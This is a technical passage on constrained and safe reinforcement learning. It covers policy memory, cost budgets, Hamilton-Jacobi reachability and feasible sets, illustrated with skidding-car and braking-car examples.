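The car behaves the same way if the limit is 2 in both states. It can go fast if it starts on a clear road, and brake and then go slow if it starts in a skid. When a quarter of starts are in a skid, this policy earns 2.5, while the best stationary policy that meets the limits earns 1. The car has to remember whether it has braked, because going fast after braking would raise B's cost to 3. The policy is optimal whatever the share of skids, because a policy that can depend on the starting state can be optimized for each start separately.

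### Why forbidding memory makes the problem hard

Gan and Mandal prove that finding a nearly optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, even if the policy may exceed each limit by a small amount. A designer who accepts the lower reward for the sake of a simpler policy may therefore still find that policy hard to compute.

The proof uses logical formulas made up of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is true, or $x_4$ is false". It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which no assignment of true and false satisfies more than, for example, 90% of the clauses. Gan and Mandal turn a formula into a process that begins at a randomly chosen clause. The policy picks one of the clause's three conditions, or gives up and earns nothing. If it picks a condition, the process moves to a state for that condition and then to a state for the condition's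 variable.

Reward and cost are equal throughout. A condition of the form "$x$ is true" yields $\gamma$ immediately, and one of the form "$x$ is false" yields nothing. At the variable, the policy can take 1 or nothing. After a "true" condition, the policy has already used the entire limit of $\gamma$ on future cost, so it must take nothing at the variable. After a "false" condition, it earns a reward only if it takes the 1.

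A stationary policy makes the same choice at a variable whichever clause led there. Taking nothing amounts to setting the variable to true, and taking the 1 to setting it to false. The policy can earn the maximum of $\gamma^3$ only if its assignment satisfies every clause, so one could tell from a nearly optimal stationary policy whether the formula is satisfiable. A policy with memory can take nothing after a "true" condition and the 1 after a "false" one, even for the same variable, so it can earn $\gamma^3$ on every formula.

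### Computing sets of attainable values

Policies with memory seem harder to find because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Gan and Mandal avoid listing the histories by computing, for each state, the set of all pairs of reward and cost values that an admissible policy (one that meets every limit) can achieve from there.

A pair $v$ belongs to the set for state $s$ if its cost is at most $d(s)$ and if it can be written as

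$$v = \sum_a \pi(a)\Big[\big(r(s,a),\,c(s,a)\big) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,w(a,s')\Big],$$

where $\pi(a)$ are action probabilities and each $w(a,s')$ is a pair from the set for the next state $s'$. This is the Bellman equation with sets of pairs in place of single values.

For the car with limits of 2, the set for A contains (1, 0) for going slow, (3, 1) for going fast, (0, 0) for waiting, and all mixtures of these. In B, braking has a reward of 0 and a cost of 2, so any further cost would break the limit. Carrying on has a cost of 5, so even a small chance of carrying on would also break the limit. The set for B therefore contains only the pairs from (0, 2) to (1, 2).

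To turn such a pair into behaviour, the controller takes the best pair for the starting state as its target. It finds action probabilities and next-state pairs that produce this target, chooses an action, and adopts the pair for the state it reaches as its new target. A car starting in B has the target (1, 2). It brakes and its target becomes (1, 0), so it goes slow. A car starting in A has the target (3, 1) and goes fast. The controller only has to store the two numbers in the target, however long the history.

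Value-set iteration computes the sets by applying the equation repeatedly. The shrinking argument for a single reward doesn't work here, and the equation has more than one solution, including the one where every set is empty. Gan and Mandal therefore start with sets that are certainly too large. If rewards and costs lie between $-1$ and 1, no value can be further from zero than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the initial sets contain all pairs in that range. Each round adds no pairs and removes only unattainable ones, and they prove that the results converge to the sets of attainable pairs.

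The exact sets are polygons whose number of sides can grow exponentially. The practical version rounds them outwards to a grid with spacing

$$\xi = (1-\gamma)\min\{\varepsilon,\, \delta/2\}.$$

Every round before the last removes at least one grid point, so the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. Following a target introduces an error of at most $\xi$ per step, and with discounting these errors add up to at most $\xi/(1-\gamma)$. The resulting policy's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best admissible policy's, and its costs exceed each limit by at most $\delta$. For a fixed $\gamma$, the computing time is polynomial in the problem size, $1/\varepsilon$, and $1/\delta$.

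With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the grid still has about 40 billion points per state, because the values range from $-100$ to 100 with a spacing of 0.001. Gan and Mandal's code searches for the corners of each polygon instead of checking every point. It converged after 37 rounds on their example, which has four states and five actions. The method also needs known transition probabilities, and each additional kind of cost multiplies the number of grid points.

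### Limits on cost already spent

A subprocess limit applies in full at every step, regardless of past cost. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a machine that incurs a cost of 0.1 at every step always has an expected discounted future cost of 1, so it meets a limit of 1 after every history. This may suit a limit on collision risk, but not a limit on fuel use, because the fuel already burned reduces what is left in the tank.

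For such cases, McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the cost incurred so far. With a budget $b$, the requirement is

$$\Pr\big(c_0 + c_1 + \cdots + c_t \le b \;\text{ for every } t\big) = 1.$$

The budget must hold on every possible run, so a budget of 1 rules out an action with a 10% chance of costing 10, even though its expected cost is 1. Refuelling can be modelled as a negative cost.

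A policy that ignores past spending must either be too cautious or risk exceeding the budget. With a budget of 2, the car again has to go slow after braking but can go fast if it started on a clear road. McMahan and Zhu add the total spent so far to the state and allow only actions that are certain to keep the total within the budget. Standard methods can then solve the enlarged problem. The best policy need not randomize, because every action an admissible policy might take has to be safe for the budget, and the controller can always take the best of them.

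Without coin tosses, a small cut in the budget can cause a large drop in the optimal reward. If the car starts in A and its budget falls from 1 to 0.99, it can no longer go fast, and its reward falls from 3 to 1. Under a limit on expected cost, it could still go fast 99% of the time and earn 2.98. The problem is also NP-hard, even with one state, because it includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. At each step the controller takes or leaves one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. With two budgets, even finding an admissible policy is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu's exact method is efficient when the costs have few digits, because few different totals can then occur. Otherwise they round the totals and allow a small overspend, which is efficient as long as the largest possible cost is not too big.

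*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state, instead of the amount spent, and updates it by the rule given earlier for replanning. Once the budget is negative, a fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step. An infinite penalty would enforce the budget with probability one, and the solutions for finite penalties approach that case as the penalty grows. Any standard learning algorithm can be used, because only the environment changes. A policy trained with many starting budgets can work for all of them.

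### Budgets when outcomes are random

Tracking the exact remaining budget is the wrong method if the limit applies to expected cost. Suppose a car has a budget of 1 and is on a wet road that leads, at no cost, to the skid B or the clear road A with equal probability. The lowest expected cost is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the budget is just sufficient. With exact tracking, the car still has a budget of 1 when it reaches either state. In A it goes fast, at a cost of 1. In B even the minimum-cost policy exceeds the budget, at a cost of 2. The expected cost is then at least 1.5, which is over the limit.

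*Beyond Hard Constraints* replaces exact tracking with a different update. Let $Q_c^*(s,a)$ be the lowest cost value attainable after taking $a$ in $s$. An action is allowed if $Q_c^*(s,a) \le b$, and the budget in the next state $s'$ is

$$b' = V_c^*(s') + \frac{b - Q_c^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The next state receives the lowest cost attainable from there, plus any slack that the chosen action left. After the wet road, the car has a budget of 0 in A and 2 in B, and the average cost is exactly 1. In general,

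$$c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b'] = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_c^*(s')] + b - Q_c^*(s,a) = b,$$

because the first two terms on the right add up to $Q_c^*(s,a)$. The expected cost therefore stays within the budget, and the next state always has at least one allowed action.

Following the same idea, the starting budget is $V_c^*(s)$ plus the slack $d - \sum_{s'} \mu(s')V_c^*(s')$, which is the same for every start. With a limit of 1 and a quarter of starts in a skid, the car's budget is 0.5 in A and 2.5 in B. Going fast has a cost of 1, more than the budget of 0.5 in A, so the rule never allows it, even with a small probability. The car always goes slow on a clear road and earns 1, half of what the average constraint allows. *Beyond Hard Constraints* acknowledges that the rule can be stricter than the original constraint, but reports only a small loss of reward in a grid world with random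 movement.

The main advantage is that $V_c^*$ and $Q_c^*$ do not depend on the reward, so a system can learn them first and then maximise reward among the allowed actions, without a multiplier. In tests on 38 tasks with fixed sets of recorded data, the method's average cost was within the limit on every task, but averages over episodes do not show whether the limit was met from each starting state.

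McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, lets the controller divide the budget itself. Along with an action, it chooses a budget $b_{s'}$ for each possible next state, subject to

$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,b_{s'} \le b.$$

Without discounting, if the car has a budget of 1.5 on the wet road, it can assign 1 to A and 2 to B. It then goes fast if it reaches A, and brakes and goes slow if it reaches B, for an average reward of 2. Equal slack would give it 0.5 in A and 2.5 in B, and it would earn only 1. Finding the best division is again as hard as the knapsack problem. McMahan's algorithm rounds the budgets and finds, in polynomial time, a policy that earns at least the optimal reward and exceeds the limit by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.

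### Starts above the limit

None of these requirements can be met from a start where $V_c^*(s)$ exceeds the limit. State-wise and subprocess constraints both require $V_c^{\pi}(s) \le d(s)$ at the start, and no policy has an expected cost below $V_c^*(s)$. An anytime budget $b$ can't be met either, because if the cumulative cost never exceeds $b$ on any run, the expected cost is at most $b$. With a limit of 1, value-set iteration without rounding ends with an empty set for B, and McMahan and Zhu's algorithm returns that the problem is infeasible.

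Requiring the limit after every history can also spread the problem to other states. If the set for a state is empty, an admissible policy cannot take any action that might lead there, however small the chance. Suppose every action on the clear road had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a skid. The lowest expected cost from A would be only 0.000002, but the set for A would also be empty.

The budget rule of *Beyond Hard Constraints* can fail from good starts for a different reason, which is that the method's guarantees assume the average limit can be met. If three quarters of episodes start in a skid, it cannot be met, because the lowest average cost is 1.5 and the slack is $-0.5$. The formula then gives a budget of $-0.5$ in A and 1.5 in B, so it allows no action from either, even though the car could avoid all cost from A.

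The finite penalty of Sootla and colleagues always produces a policy, but the policy may not be careful. Suppose the car starts in B with a budget of 1. Braking and carrying on both exhaust the budget, and the penalty afterwards is the same however far the car has exceeded the budget. Carrying on earns 4 before the penalty begins and braking earns nothing, so the car carries on.

A designer can make subprocess limits attainable by setting $d(s) = \max\{d, V_c^*(s)\}$. The minimum-cost policy then meets every limit after every history. For the car with $d = 1$, the limits are 1 in A and 2 in B. The best policy goes fast from A, and from B it brakes and then goes slow. CPO's recovery steps would move away from this policy. From B, the limit equals the minimum cost, so reward only decides between actions that cost the same, such as waiting and going slow after braking.

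## Which states can be kept safe

A hard constraint allows no violations. If every violation has a positive cost, this is the same as a cost limit of zero. The car in the earlier example can meet that limit from the clear road but not from the skid. The skid is an obvious problem, but a violation can also be certain long before it happens.

A state can be safe but infeasible, as can happen with the vehicle that Ma and colleagues describe, which has to stop before an obstacle. Suppose the vehicle is a car that can brake at up to 8 m/s² instead of 5, so that it needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If it is travelling at that speed and the obstacle is 20 metres away, its state is safe because it has not hit anything, but infeasible because it will crash whatever the driver does.

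The driver's choices still matter. Under full braking the car hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \times 8 \times 20} \approx 9$ m/s, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy. If the driver waits half a second before braking, the impact speed is about 15.5 m/s. These two crashes count the same under a rule that only forbids collisions.

Control engineers often use "safe" in a stronger sense. Fisac (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calls the unacceptable states the failure set and the states from which failure is unavoidable the unsafe set. By this definition, the car is already unsafe at 20 metres.

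### Feasible sets

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, express the constraint as a function $h(s)$ that is positive if state $s$ is a violation and zero or negative otherwise. For the braking car, $h$ can be minus the distance to the obstacle. They assume that the current state and action fully determine the next state. The feasible set of a policy $\pi$ is then

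$$S_f^{\pi} = \{\,s : h(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for every } t, \text{ starting from } s_0 = s \text{ and following } \pi\,\}.$$

The largest feasible set, $S_f$, contains every state from which at least one policy avoids all violations. A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. A car moving at that speed 30 metres from an obstacle is therefore outside this driver's feasible set, but it is inside the largest one because harder braking can stop it in time.

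A single stationary policy can avoid violations from every state in $S_f$. If a trajectory has no violations, the part after its first step has none either, so every feasible state has an action that leads to another feasible state. A policy that always takes such an action never leaves $S_f$. States well inside the set may have many such actions, and the policy can choose among them by reward. Yu and colleagues point out that the safest action is necessary only at the boundary.

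These definitions also cover a total budget if the state includes the amount left. Yu and colleagues set $h$ to the negative of that amount, so that exceeding the budget counts as a violation.

### The worst violation ahead

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, computes the states from which a system cannot avoid failure. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that it can also allow for disturbances, such as wind acting on a drone, by assuming that they are as harmful as possible. For example, if the car's brakes might deliver anything between 6 and 8 m/s², the worst case is 6 m/s², and the car needs 33 metres to stop. Ganai and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can be too conservative.

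Without disturbances, and with time divided into steps, the central quantity is the worst-violation value:

$$V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max_{t \ge 0} h(s_t), \qquad V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi} V_h^{\pi}(s).$$

A state is in the feasible set of $\pi$ exactly when $V_h^{\pi}(s) \le 0$, and in the largest feasible set exactly when $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. For a car moving at speed $v$, at distance $z$ from the obstacle, full braking gives $V_h^* = v^2/16 - z$ if time is continuous. At 20 m/s the car needs 25 metres to stop, so $V_h^*$ is 5 when the obstacle is 20 metres away and $-5$ when it is 30 metres away.

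The worst violation on a trajectory is either the present one or the worst of the later ones. If $s'$ is the next state, a fixed policy therefore satisfies $V_h^{\pi}(s) = \max\{h(s), V_h^{\pi}(s')\}$. No action can change $h(s)$, so the best action is the one with the lowest value at the next state:

$$V_h^*(s) = \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a V_h^*(s')\Big\}.$$

This is the safety Bellman equation. In continuous time, with the state changing at a rate $f(s,a,w)$ that depends on the action $a$ and a disturbance $w$, Ganai and colleagues give the corresponding condition as

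$$0 = \max\Big\{h(s) - V(s,t),\; \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_a \max_w \nabla_s V^{\top} f(s,a,w)\Big\}.$$

Either the current violation is the worst one, or the value stays constant along the trajectory that results from the best action and the worst disturbance.

A coarse version of the braking task shows how the recursion works. The car's speed $v$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it either keeps its speed or reduces it by one, then moves forward by its new speed. As before, $h = -z$, with $z$ now in cells. The car can continue past the obstacle in this model, so that $h$ measures how far it overshoots. The table shows the recursion applied at a distance of 2, starting from the guess $V = h$.

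| Speed | Initial guess | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Each round accounts for one more step. After one round, the car at speed 3 still seems able to avoid a crash, because braking to speed 2 takes it exactly to the obstacle. The second round includes the next step, in which the car must move at least one more cell and therefore crashes. Further rounds change nothing. The result at any distance is $V_h^* = v(v-1)/2 - z$, so a car at speed 3 needs a distance of at least 3 to avoid a crash.

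The same calculation on a fine grid soon becomes too large as the number of state dimensions grows. With 100 grid points per dimension, a grid for a system with six state dimensions has a trillion points. Ganai and colleagues report that grid methods have been practical only up to about that size.

### Discounting the worst violation

Larger systems need learned estimates, which usually start from arbitrary guesses, and the safety Bellman equation does not always correct a bad guess. If the car is parked at a distance of 2, its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation reads $V = \max\{-2, V\}$, and every number from $-2$ upwards satisfies it. If the initial guess is 5, the estimate stays at 5, which wrongly marks the parked car as certain to crash.

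Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor, building on Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. The discounted equation is

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{h(s),\; \min_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked car, only $V = -2$ satisfies the equation. More generally, taking minima and maxima cannot widen the gap between two guesses at $V$, so the argument that this gap shrinks for a single reward also applies here. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly therefore converges to a single solution. The system can learn from observed steps, without a model of the dynamics, by moving its estimate for a state towards the right-hand side.

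Fisac and colleagues checked sets learned in this way against analytic and numerical solutions, and applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. Yu and colleagues tested it on a point moving along a line with acceleration of at most 0.5 in either direction. Its position and velocity must both stay between $-5$ and 5. A point moving at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2$ to stop, so from the centre it can stop before reaching the position limit at speed 2 but not at speed 3. The learned feasible set closely matched the numerical solution. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the discounted equation to tasks in which the system must also reach a goal.

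Discounting also introduces an error. It can lower the value of a state but never raise it, so a learned feasible set may include states from which a crash is certain. In the coarse task, the discounted value at speed 3 is $2\gamma + \gamma^2 - z$. At a distance of 2, this is 0.61 for $\gamma = 0.9$, so the state is correctly classified as infeasible, but for $\gamma = 0.7$ it is $-0.11$, and the state is wrongly classified as feasible. The error can matter even when $\gamma$ is close to 1. If a simulation of the original car advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the car covers each step at the speed it had when that step began, it needs 26 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value puts the boundary of the feasible set at 23.8 metres. The error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but the recursion then converges more slowly.

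### Using the cost value as a test

The cost value can also test feasibility. If each step in violation has cost 1 and every other step has cost 0, then $V_c^*(s) = 0$ exactly when some policy avoids all violations from $s$. In exact arithmetic, this test therefore selects the same states as $V_h^*(s) \le 0$. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat both values as feasibility functions, which are zero or negative only where the constraint can hold forever.

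The two tests respond differently to errors in the estimated values. $V_c$ cannot fall below zero, so all feasible states have the lowest possible value, and any positive error makes a feasible state look infeasible. Accepting estimates up to, say, 0.01 would allow for small errors but also admit some infeasible states, because with $\gamma = 0.99$ a single unavoidable violation 500 steps ahead adds less than 0.007 to the cost value. $V_h$ is well below zero in the interior of the feasible set. In the braking task, an error of one metre in $V_h$ can misclassify only cars whose distance is within a metre of the boundary. Yang and colleagues consider $V_h$ more suitable than $V_c$ when the constraint is a continuous quantity such as distance.

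This advantage depends on how the designer defines $h$. Ganai and colleagues set it to zero in every safe state, so their $V_h$ is never negative. Suppose instead that $h$ is $-1$ in safe states and 1 in violations. An unavoidable violation $t$ steps ahead then gives a discounted value of $2\gamma^t - 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is negative if the violation is more than 68 steps away, so the state looks feasible.

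In infeasible states, $V_c$ measures how long violations last and $V_h$ measures how severe the worst one is. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the undiscounted $V_c$ is 1 for every crash. If $h$ is minus the distance to the obstacle and the model lets the car continue past it, $V_h$ is 5 for immediate full braking and 15 for braking half a second late. Minimising $V_h$ therefore favours braking immediately, which makes the impact slower.

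However, sums over time can sometimes be used to find such sets. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a running cost whose accumulated value is negative in exactly those states from which the system can enter a given set within the time allowed.

### The task's constraint and the designer's constraint

A hard constraint applies at every future step, but a controller that plans ahead can usually check only a limited number of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish the real-time constraint, which the task imposes ($h(s_t) \le 0$ at every future step), from the virtual-time constraint, which the designer uses in planning or training. The virtual-time constraint may take a different form, but it must be at least as strict as the real-time constraint in the current state.

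A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the designer's constraint from there. An initially feasible state is endlessly feasible if every later state is also initially feasible, whichever permitted actions the controller takes. This requirement is demanding because the designer's constraint may permit several actions, and the controller chooses among them by reward.

Suppose the designer of the coarse braking task requires only that there be no violation now or after the next step. At speed 3 and distance 2, the car can meet this requirement by braking to speed 2, so the state is initially feasible. One step later, no action meets the requirement. At speed 3 and distance 3, the car could stop in time by braking at every step, so the state belongs to the largest feasible set. But the requirement also lets the car keep its speed and arrive at the obstacle at speed 3, so the state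 is not endlessly feasible.

Checking too few steps therefore makes the initially feasible region too large and the endlessly feasible region too small. Write $I_n$ and $E_n$ for these regions when the designer checks the task's constraint over the next $n$ steps. Yang and colleagues prove that, for $n < m$,

$$E_n \subseteq E_m \subseteq S_f \subseteq I_m \subseteq I_n.$$

With an infinite horizon, both regions equal $S_f$. The ordering is not guaranteed to hold for constraints stricter than the task's own, which can exclude states that the car could keep safe.

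Each policy also has an endlessly feasible region, the set of states from which it satisfies the designer's constraint at every later step. This region lies inside $S_f$ because the policy never violates the task's constraint from those states. For the optimal policy under the designer's constraint, the region also contains every endlessly feasible state. If the constraint makes every state in $S_f$ endlessly feasible, the designer can therefore use the optimal policy from any of them. The requirement $V_h^{\pi}(s) \le 0$ achieves this because it covers all future steps in a single condition. So does $V_c^{\pi}(s) \le 0$, if the values are exact.

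Yang and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated car that could brake at up to 10 m/s² and had to avoid a crash while braking as gently as possible. One controller used model predictive control, which makes a new plan at every step and carries out only its first action. When it checked only a few steps ahead, it braked too late from some states in the largest feasible set and crashed. As the number of steps increased, the region from which it avoided crashes grew and the initially feasible region shrank. At ten steps, or one second, both regions nearly matched the largest feasible set.

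They also tried control barrier functions, which limit how quickly the car may use up its safety margin. Their function was $B = kv^2 - z$, and the margin $-B$ could shrink by at most a tenth per step. With $k = 0.05$, the feasible region matched the one from reachability, but the car started braking earlier. With $k = 0.5$, a car at 10 m/s would need 50 metres, although it can stop in 5.

In a second task, a unicycle had to pass a round obstacle. Some trajectories avoided the obstacle despite starting from states that were infeasible under the barrier function, so a state that fails the designer's constraint may still be feasible for the task. A neural network trained to estimate $V_h$ gave a larger feasible region than the barrier functions did.

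These are small problems with predictable dynamics, and even the braking boundary is approximate. The formula $V_h = v^2/20 - z$ treats time as continuous and gives a stopping distance of 20 metres at 20 m/s, but the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, and a car in it needs 21 metres.

### Why a policy's feasible set grows during training

A randomly initialized policy may brake too late or not at all, so it avoids violations from only a few states. In the braking experiment, the learned policy's feasible region was small after 10 training iterations, and fast cars crashed. After 10,000 iterations, the region was close to the largest feasible set. The largest feasible set did not change during training because the brakes and the obstacle stayed the same.

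The feasible set grows because of how the policy is updated. Inside the old policy's feasible set, the new policy may choose actions by reward, but only among those that keep the next state in the set. It therefore never leaves the set, and every state there remains feasible under the new policy. Outside the set, the new policy chooses the action whose next state has the lowest worst-violation value under the old policy. If a safe state outside the set has an action that leads into it, the new policy takes such an action, and the state becomes feasible.

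In the coarse task, the feasible set of a policy that never brakes contains only states where the car is parked. After one update, the policy brakes at speed 1, which adds the speed-1 states to the set. The second update adds states with speed 2 and a distance of at least 1, since braking there slows the car to speed 1 without a violation. The third adds states with speed 3 and a distance of at least 3, and the policy's feasible set is then the largest possible.

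Yang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this procedure expands the feasible set at every update and converges to the optimal policy. The proof assumes accurate values. If a neural network misclassifies an infeasible state as feasible, the new policy may enter it to gain reward, and states that were feasible under the old policy can then drop out of the set.

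## Maximising reward in feasible states and minimising cost elsewhere

The update rule that enlarges a policy's feasible set chooses actions by reward inside the set and by worst violation outside it. Yu and colleagues build the same division into the objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_s \mu(s)\Big[V_r^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{s \in S_f\} - V_h^{\pi}(s)\,\mathbb{1}\{s \notin S_f\}\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_h^{\pi}(s) \le 0 \;\text{ for every starting state } s \in S_f.$$

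The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, so each starting state contributes only one of the two terms. A feasible starting state contributes its reward value, and the policy must avoid every violation from there. An infeasible one contributes the negative of the worst violation ahead, and has no constraint because no policy could meet one.

The largest feasible set, $S_f$, depends on the environment and not on the policy. The constraint therefore still applies at a state in $S_f$ even if the current policy can't meet the cost limit from there. Yu and colleagues prove that if the starting states include all of $S_f$, any policy that meets the constraint has $S_f$ as its own feasible set. If they include only part of $S_f$, such a policy may still exceed the cost limit from feasible states that it never reaches from a feasible starting state.

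Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, revised this objective. Their framework, RESPO, measures harm by the sum of all future violations instead of the worst one:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_s \mu(s)\Big[(1-\phi^*(s))\,V_r^{\pi}(s) - \phi^*(s)\,V_c^{\pi}(s)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}(s) = 0 \;\text{ for every starting state } s \in S_f.$$

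Here the cost of a step is the size of the violation, and $\phi^*(s)$ is the probability that a minimum-cost policy starting from $s$ ever commits a violation. If nothing is random, $\phi^*$ is 0 in feasible states and 1 in infeasible ones, so it distinguishes the two kinds of state just as the indicators do. The constraint rules out all violations because costs are never negative.

Later work mostly uses the worst violation. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) treat maximising reward in feasible states and minimising cost elsewhere as separate problems, and learn from recorded data. They start with summed cost but replace it with the worst violation, because a neural network's estimate of $V_c$ is rarely exactly zero. *FAITH* (2026) and *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent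 Feasibility Guidance* (2026) also minimise the worst violation outside the feasible set.

Under a hard constraint, increasing the reward from feasible starts never worsens the violation from infeasible ones, and reducing the violation never lowers the reward. The two can therefore be added even though one might count parcels and the other metres. The sum seems to imply that a metre of violation from one start is worth a parcel delivered from another, but this doesn't matter when there is no trade-off between them.

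### Why the two halves do not compete

Suppose there are finitely many states and actions, every violation has a positive cost, and every other step has zero cost. Transitions may be random, provided "feasible" means that some policy avoids violations with certainty. An action is safe if it has zero cost and can lead only to feasible states.

1. A policy that avoids every violation from a feasible state never leaves $S_f$, because every state it reaches is feasible too. What the policy would do outside $S_f$ therefore has no effect on the reward from feasible starts.
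2. Choosing among safe actions by reward is an ordinary Markov decision problem confined to $S_f$. Some stationary policy therefore earns the highest reward from every feasible state at once.
3. Any policy that takes only safe actions inside $S_f$ has a cost value of zero there. If the process starts outside and enters $S_f$, it incurs no further cost, whichever of these policies it follows.
4. Outside $S_f$, the best action for reducing cost solves
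$$V_c^*(s) = \min_a \Big\{c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_c^*(s')\Big\},$$
where $V_c^*(s') = 0$ for every feasible $s'$. The solution is the same however the policy earns its reward inside.

Maximising reward and minimising cost apply to different states, so one stationary policy can earn the highest reward possible without violations from every feasible start and have the lowest possible cost from every infeasible one. Choosing this policy doesn't require the starting distribution $\mu$, so it is optimal for every $\mu$. It also remains optimal if the cost part of the objective is multiplied by any positive number.

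The argument also holds for the worst violation in a deterministic environment. From an infeasible start, the worst violation happens outside $S_f$, so the choice among safe actions inside $S_f$ cannot affect it.

Under this policy, the car goes slow in A and brakes in B, whatever share $\beta$ of episodes starts in a skid. With a cost limit of zero, Altman's problem has no solution when $\beta$ is above zero, because the lowest average cost is $2\beta$.

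Ties are still possible in two cases. If every episode starts in a skid, no feasible start contributes any reward, and the objective has the same value whether the agent waits or goes slow after braking. If no episode starts in a skid, the action in B makes no difference.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do not average over starting states. Among the policies with the largest possible feasible region, they look for the one with the highest reward value from every state in that region. Under a limit on average cost, such a policy usually would not exist. Independence from $\mu$ also helps when learning from recorded data. Zheng and colleagues average over the states in their data instead of the starting states, which leaves the ideal policy unchanged as long as the data cover the relevant states and actions.

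### What goes wrong with a positive limit

Suppose the car has a cost limit of 1 from each start. The natural extension calls a start feasible if $V_c^*(s) \le 1$, maximises reward within the limit from feasible starts, and minimises cost from the others. A is then feasible and B is not.

From A, the car should go fast, which earns 3 and costs exactly 1. From B, it should brake and then go slow. But it is in A after braking, and a stationary policy has only one probability $p$ of going fast there. The reward from A is $1+2p$ and the cost from B is $2+p$, so the combined objective is

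$$(1-\beta)(1+2p) - \beta(2+p).$$

Each unit of $p$ adds $2(1-\beta)$ through the reward half and subtracts $\beta$ through the cost half. The car should therefore always go fast if $\beta$ is below 2/3, and never if it is above. The best choice again depends on the starting distribution, and also on the relative weight of reward and cost. Multiplying the cost half by 10, for example, moves the switch to $\beta = 1/6$.

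The third step of the argument fails because a policy that meets the limit in A may still incur some cost there. Permitted policies can therefore add different amounts to the cost of an episode that started in B.

The first step can also fail, because a process that meets a positive limit may later leave the feasible set. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the cost limit is 1, and a machine incurs no cost now but an unavoidable cost of 1.05 at the next step. Its cost value is 0.945 now, which is within the limit, but rises to 1.05 one step later, which exceeds it. Actions taken outside the feasible set can then affect the total reward from a starting state inside it.

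A policy with memory avoids the conflict, as it did for subprocess limits. If costs are deterministic, adding the remaining budget to the state also avoids it. A car that starts in A has a budget of 1, while a car that has braked in a skid is in A with a budget of $-1$, so a stationary policy on the larger state space can choose different actions for them.

### A large enough penalty gives the same policy

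Under a hard constraint with summed cost, the optimal policy can be described more simply, without dividing states into feasible and infeasible ones. It is the policy that maximises reward among those with the lowest cost. In feasible states the lowest cost is zero, so minimising cost already means avoiding violations. In infeasible states, if several policies tie for the lowest cost, this description also selects the one with the highest reward.

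A fixed penalty can produce it too. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy just described, and subtract $k$ times the cost from the reward. Any policy $\pi$ that costs more than necessary from some state $s$ is worse than $\hat\pi$ there if

$$k > \frac{V_r^{\pi}(s) - V_r^{\hat\pi}(s)}{V_c^{\pi}(s) - V_c^*(s)}.$$

A finite problem has finitely many states and deterministic stationary policies, so one of these ratios is the largest. Any penalty above it leads to a policy that has the lowest possible cost from every state and the highest reward among such policies.

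For the car, any penalty above the threshold of 2 gives the same policy as the split objective. An average cost limit of 1 required a penalty of exactly 2, at which going slow and going fast were equally good. With the split objective, the designer can set a higher penalty because the policy does not have to incur cost up to a limit.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a related result for deterministic systems in which failure is permanent. The result applies to starting states from which the system can avoid failure forever. Viability theory, a branch of control theory, calls the set of these states the viability kernel. For these states, any sufficiently large finite penalty makes every optimal controller of the penalised problem both safe and optimal for the constrained problem. The paper describes the constrained problem as essentially an unconstrained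 one inside the viability kernel, which is the second step of the argument above.

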